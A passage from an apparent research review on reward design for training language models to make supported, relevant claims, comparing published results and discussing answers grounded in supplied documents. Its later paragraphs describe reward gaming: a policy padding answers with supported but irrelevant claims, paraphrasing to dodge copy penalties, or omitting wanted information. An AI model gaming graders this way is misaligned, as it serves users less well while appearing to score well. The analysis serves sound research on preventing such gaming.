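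The same paper also raises doubts about the all-or-nothing reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that this reward cut the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the same model, the share rose from 69.3% to 70.4%. The two papers used different training questions and scoring programs, but their results differ so much that neither reliably predicts what another developer would get.

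Rewarding supported claims probably can make answers more accurate, since Meta's team and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* both found large gains, using different models. The size of the gain in a new setting is unknown. The evidence for the relevance term is weaker. It comes from one ablation at Meta, where the reward and the test were similar because both asked a language model whether the new answer was better than the untrained model's. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the term, but their run was too short to be conclusive.

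### What carries over to a supplied context

When a model answers from a supplied document, nobody has to choose the evidence or run a search for every claim, so the 20-point difference between web search and Wikipedia doesn't arise. Li and colleagues' small truth model would be no use, because it judges a claim without any text, and whether a contract supports a claim depends on the contract. Their checklist would transfer more easily, since a developer could write it from the document before training.

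An extractor can still produce a different list of claims each time, and a grader or checker can still reject supported claims. Irrelevant claims may be an even greater problem, because the policy can easily take supported statements from the document. If a visitor asks whether a ten-year-old pays to enter the museum, the policy can add the opening hours, and every added claim will pass. A penalty on copying wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the policy can also paraphrase the document.

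FACTS Grounding disqualifies an answer that fails to address the request, but an answer that addresses it and then adds padding would probably pass. A developer could instead have a language model test each claim for relevance, as Amatya and colleagues did. With a filter as unreliable as theirs, nearly half of the claims denied a reward would be relevant, and the policy could learn to leave out information the user wanted.
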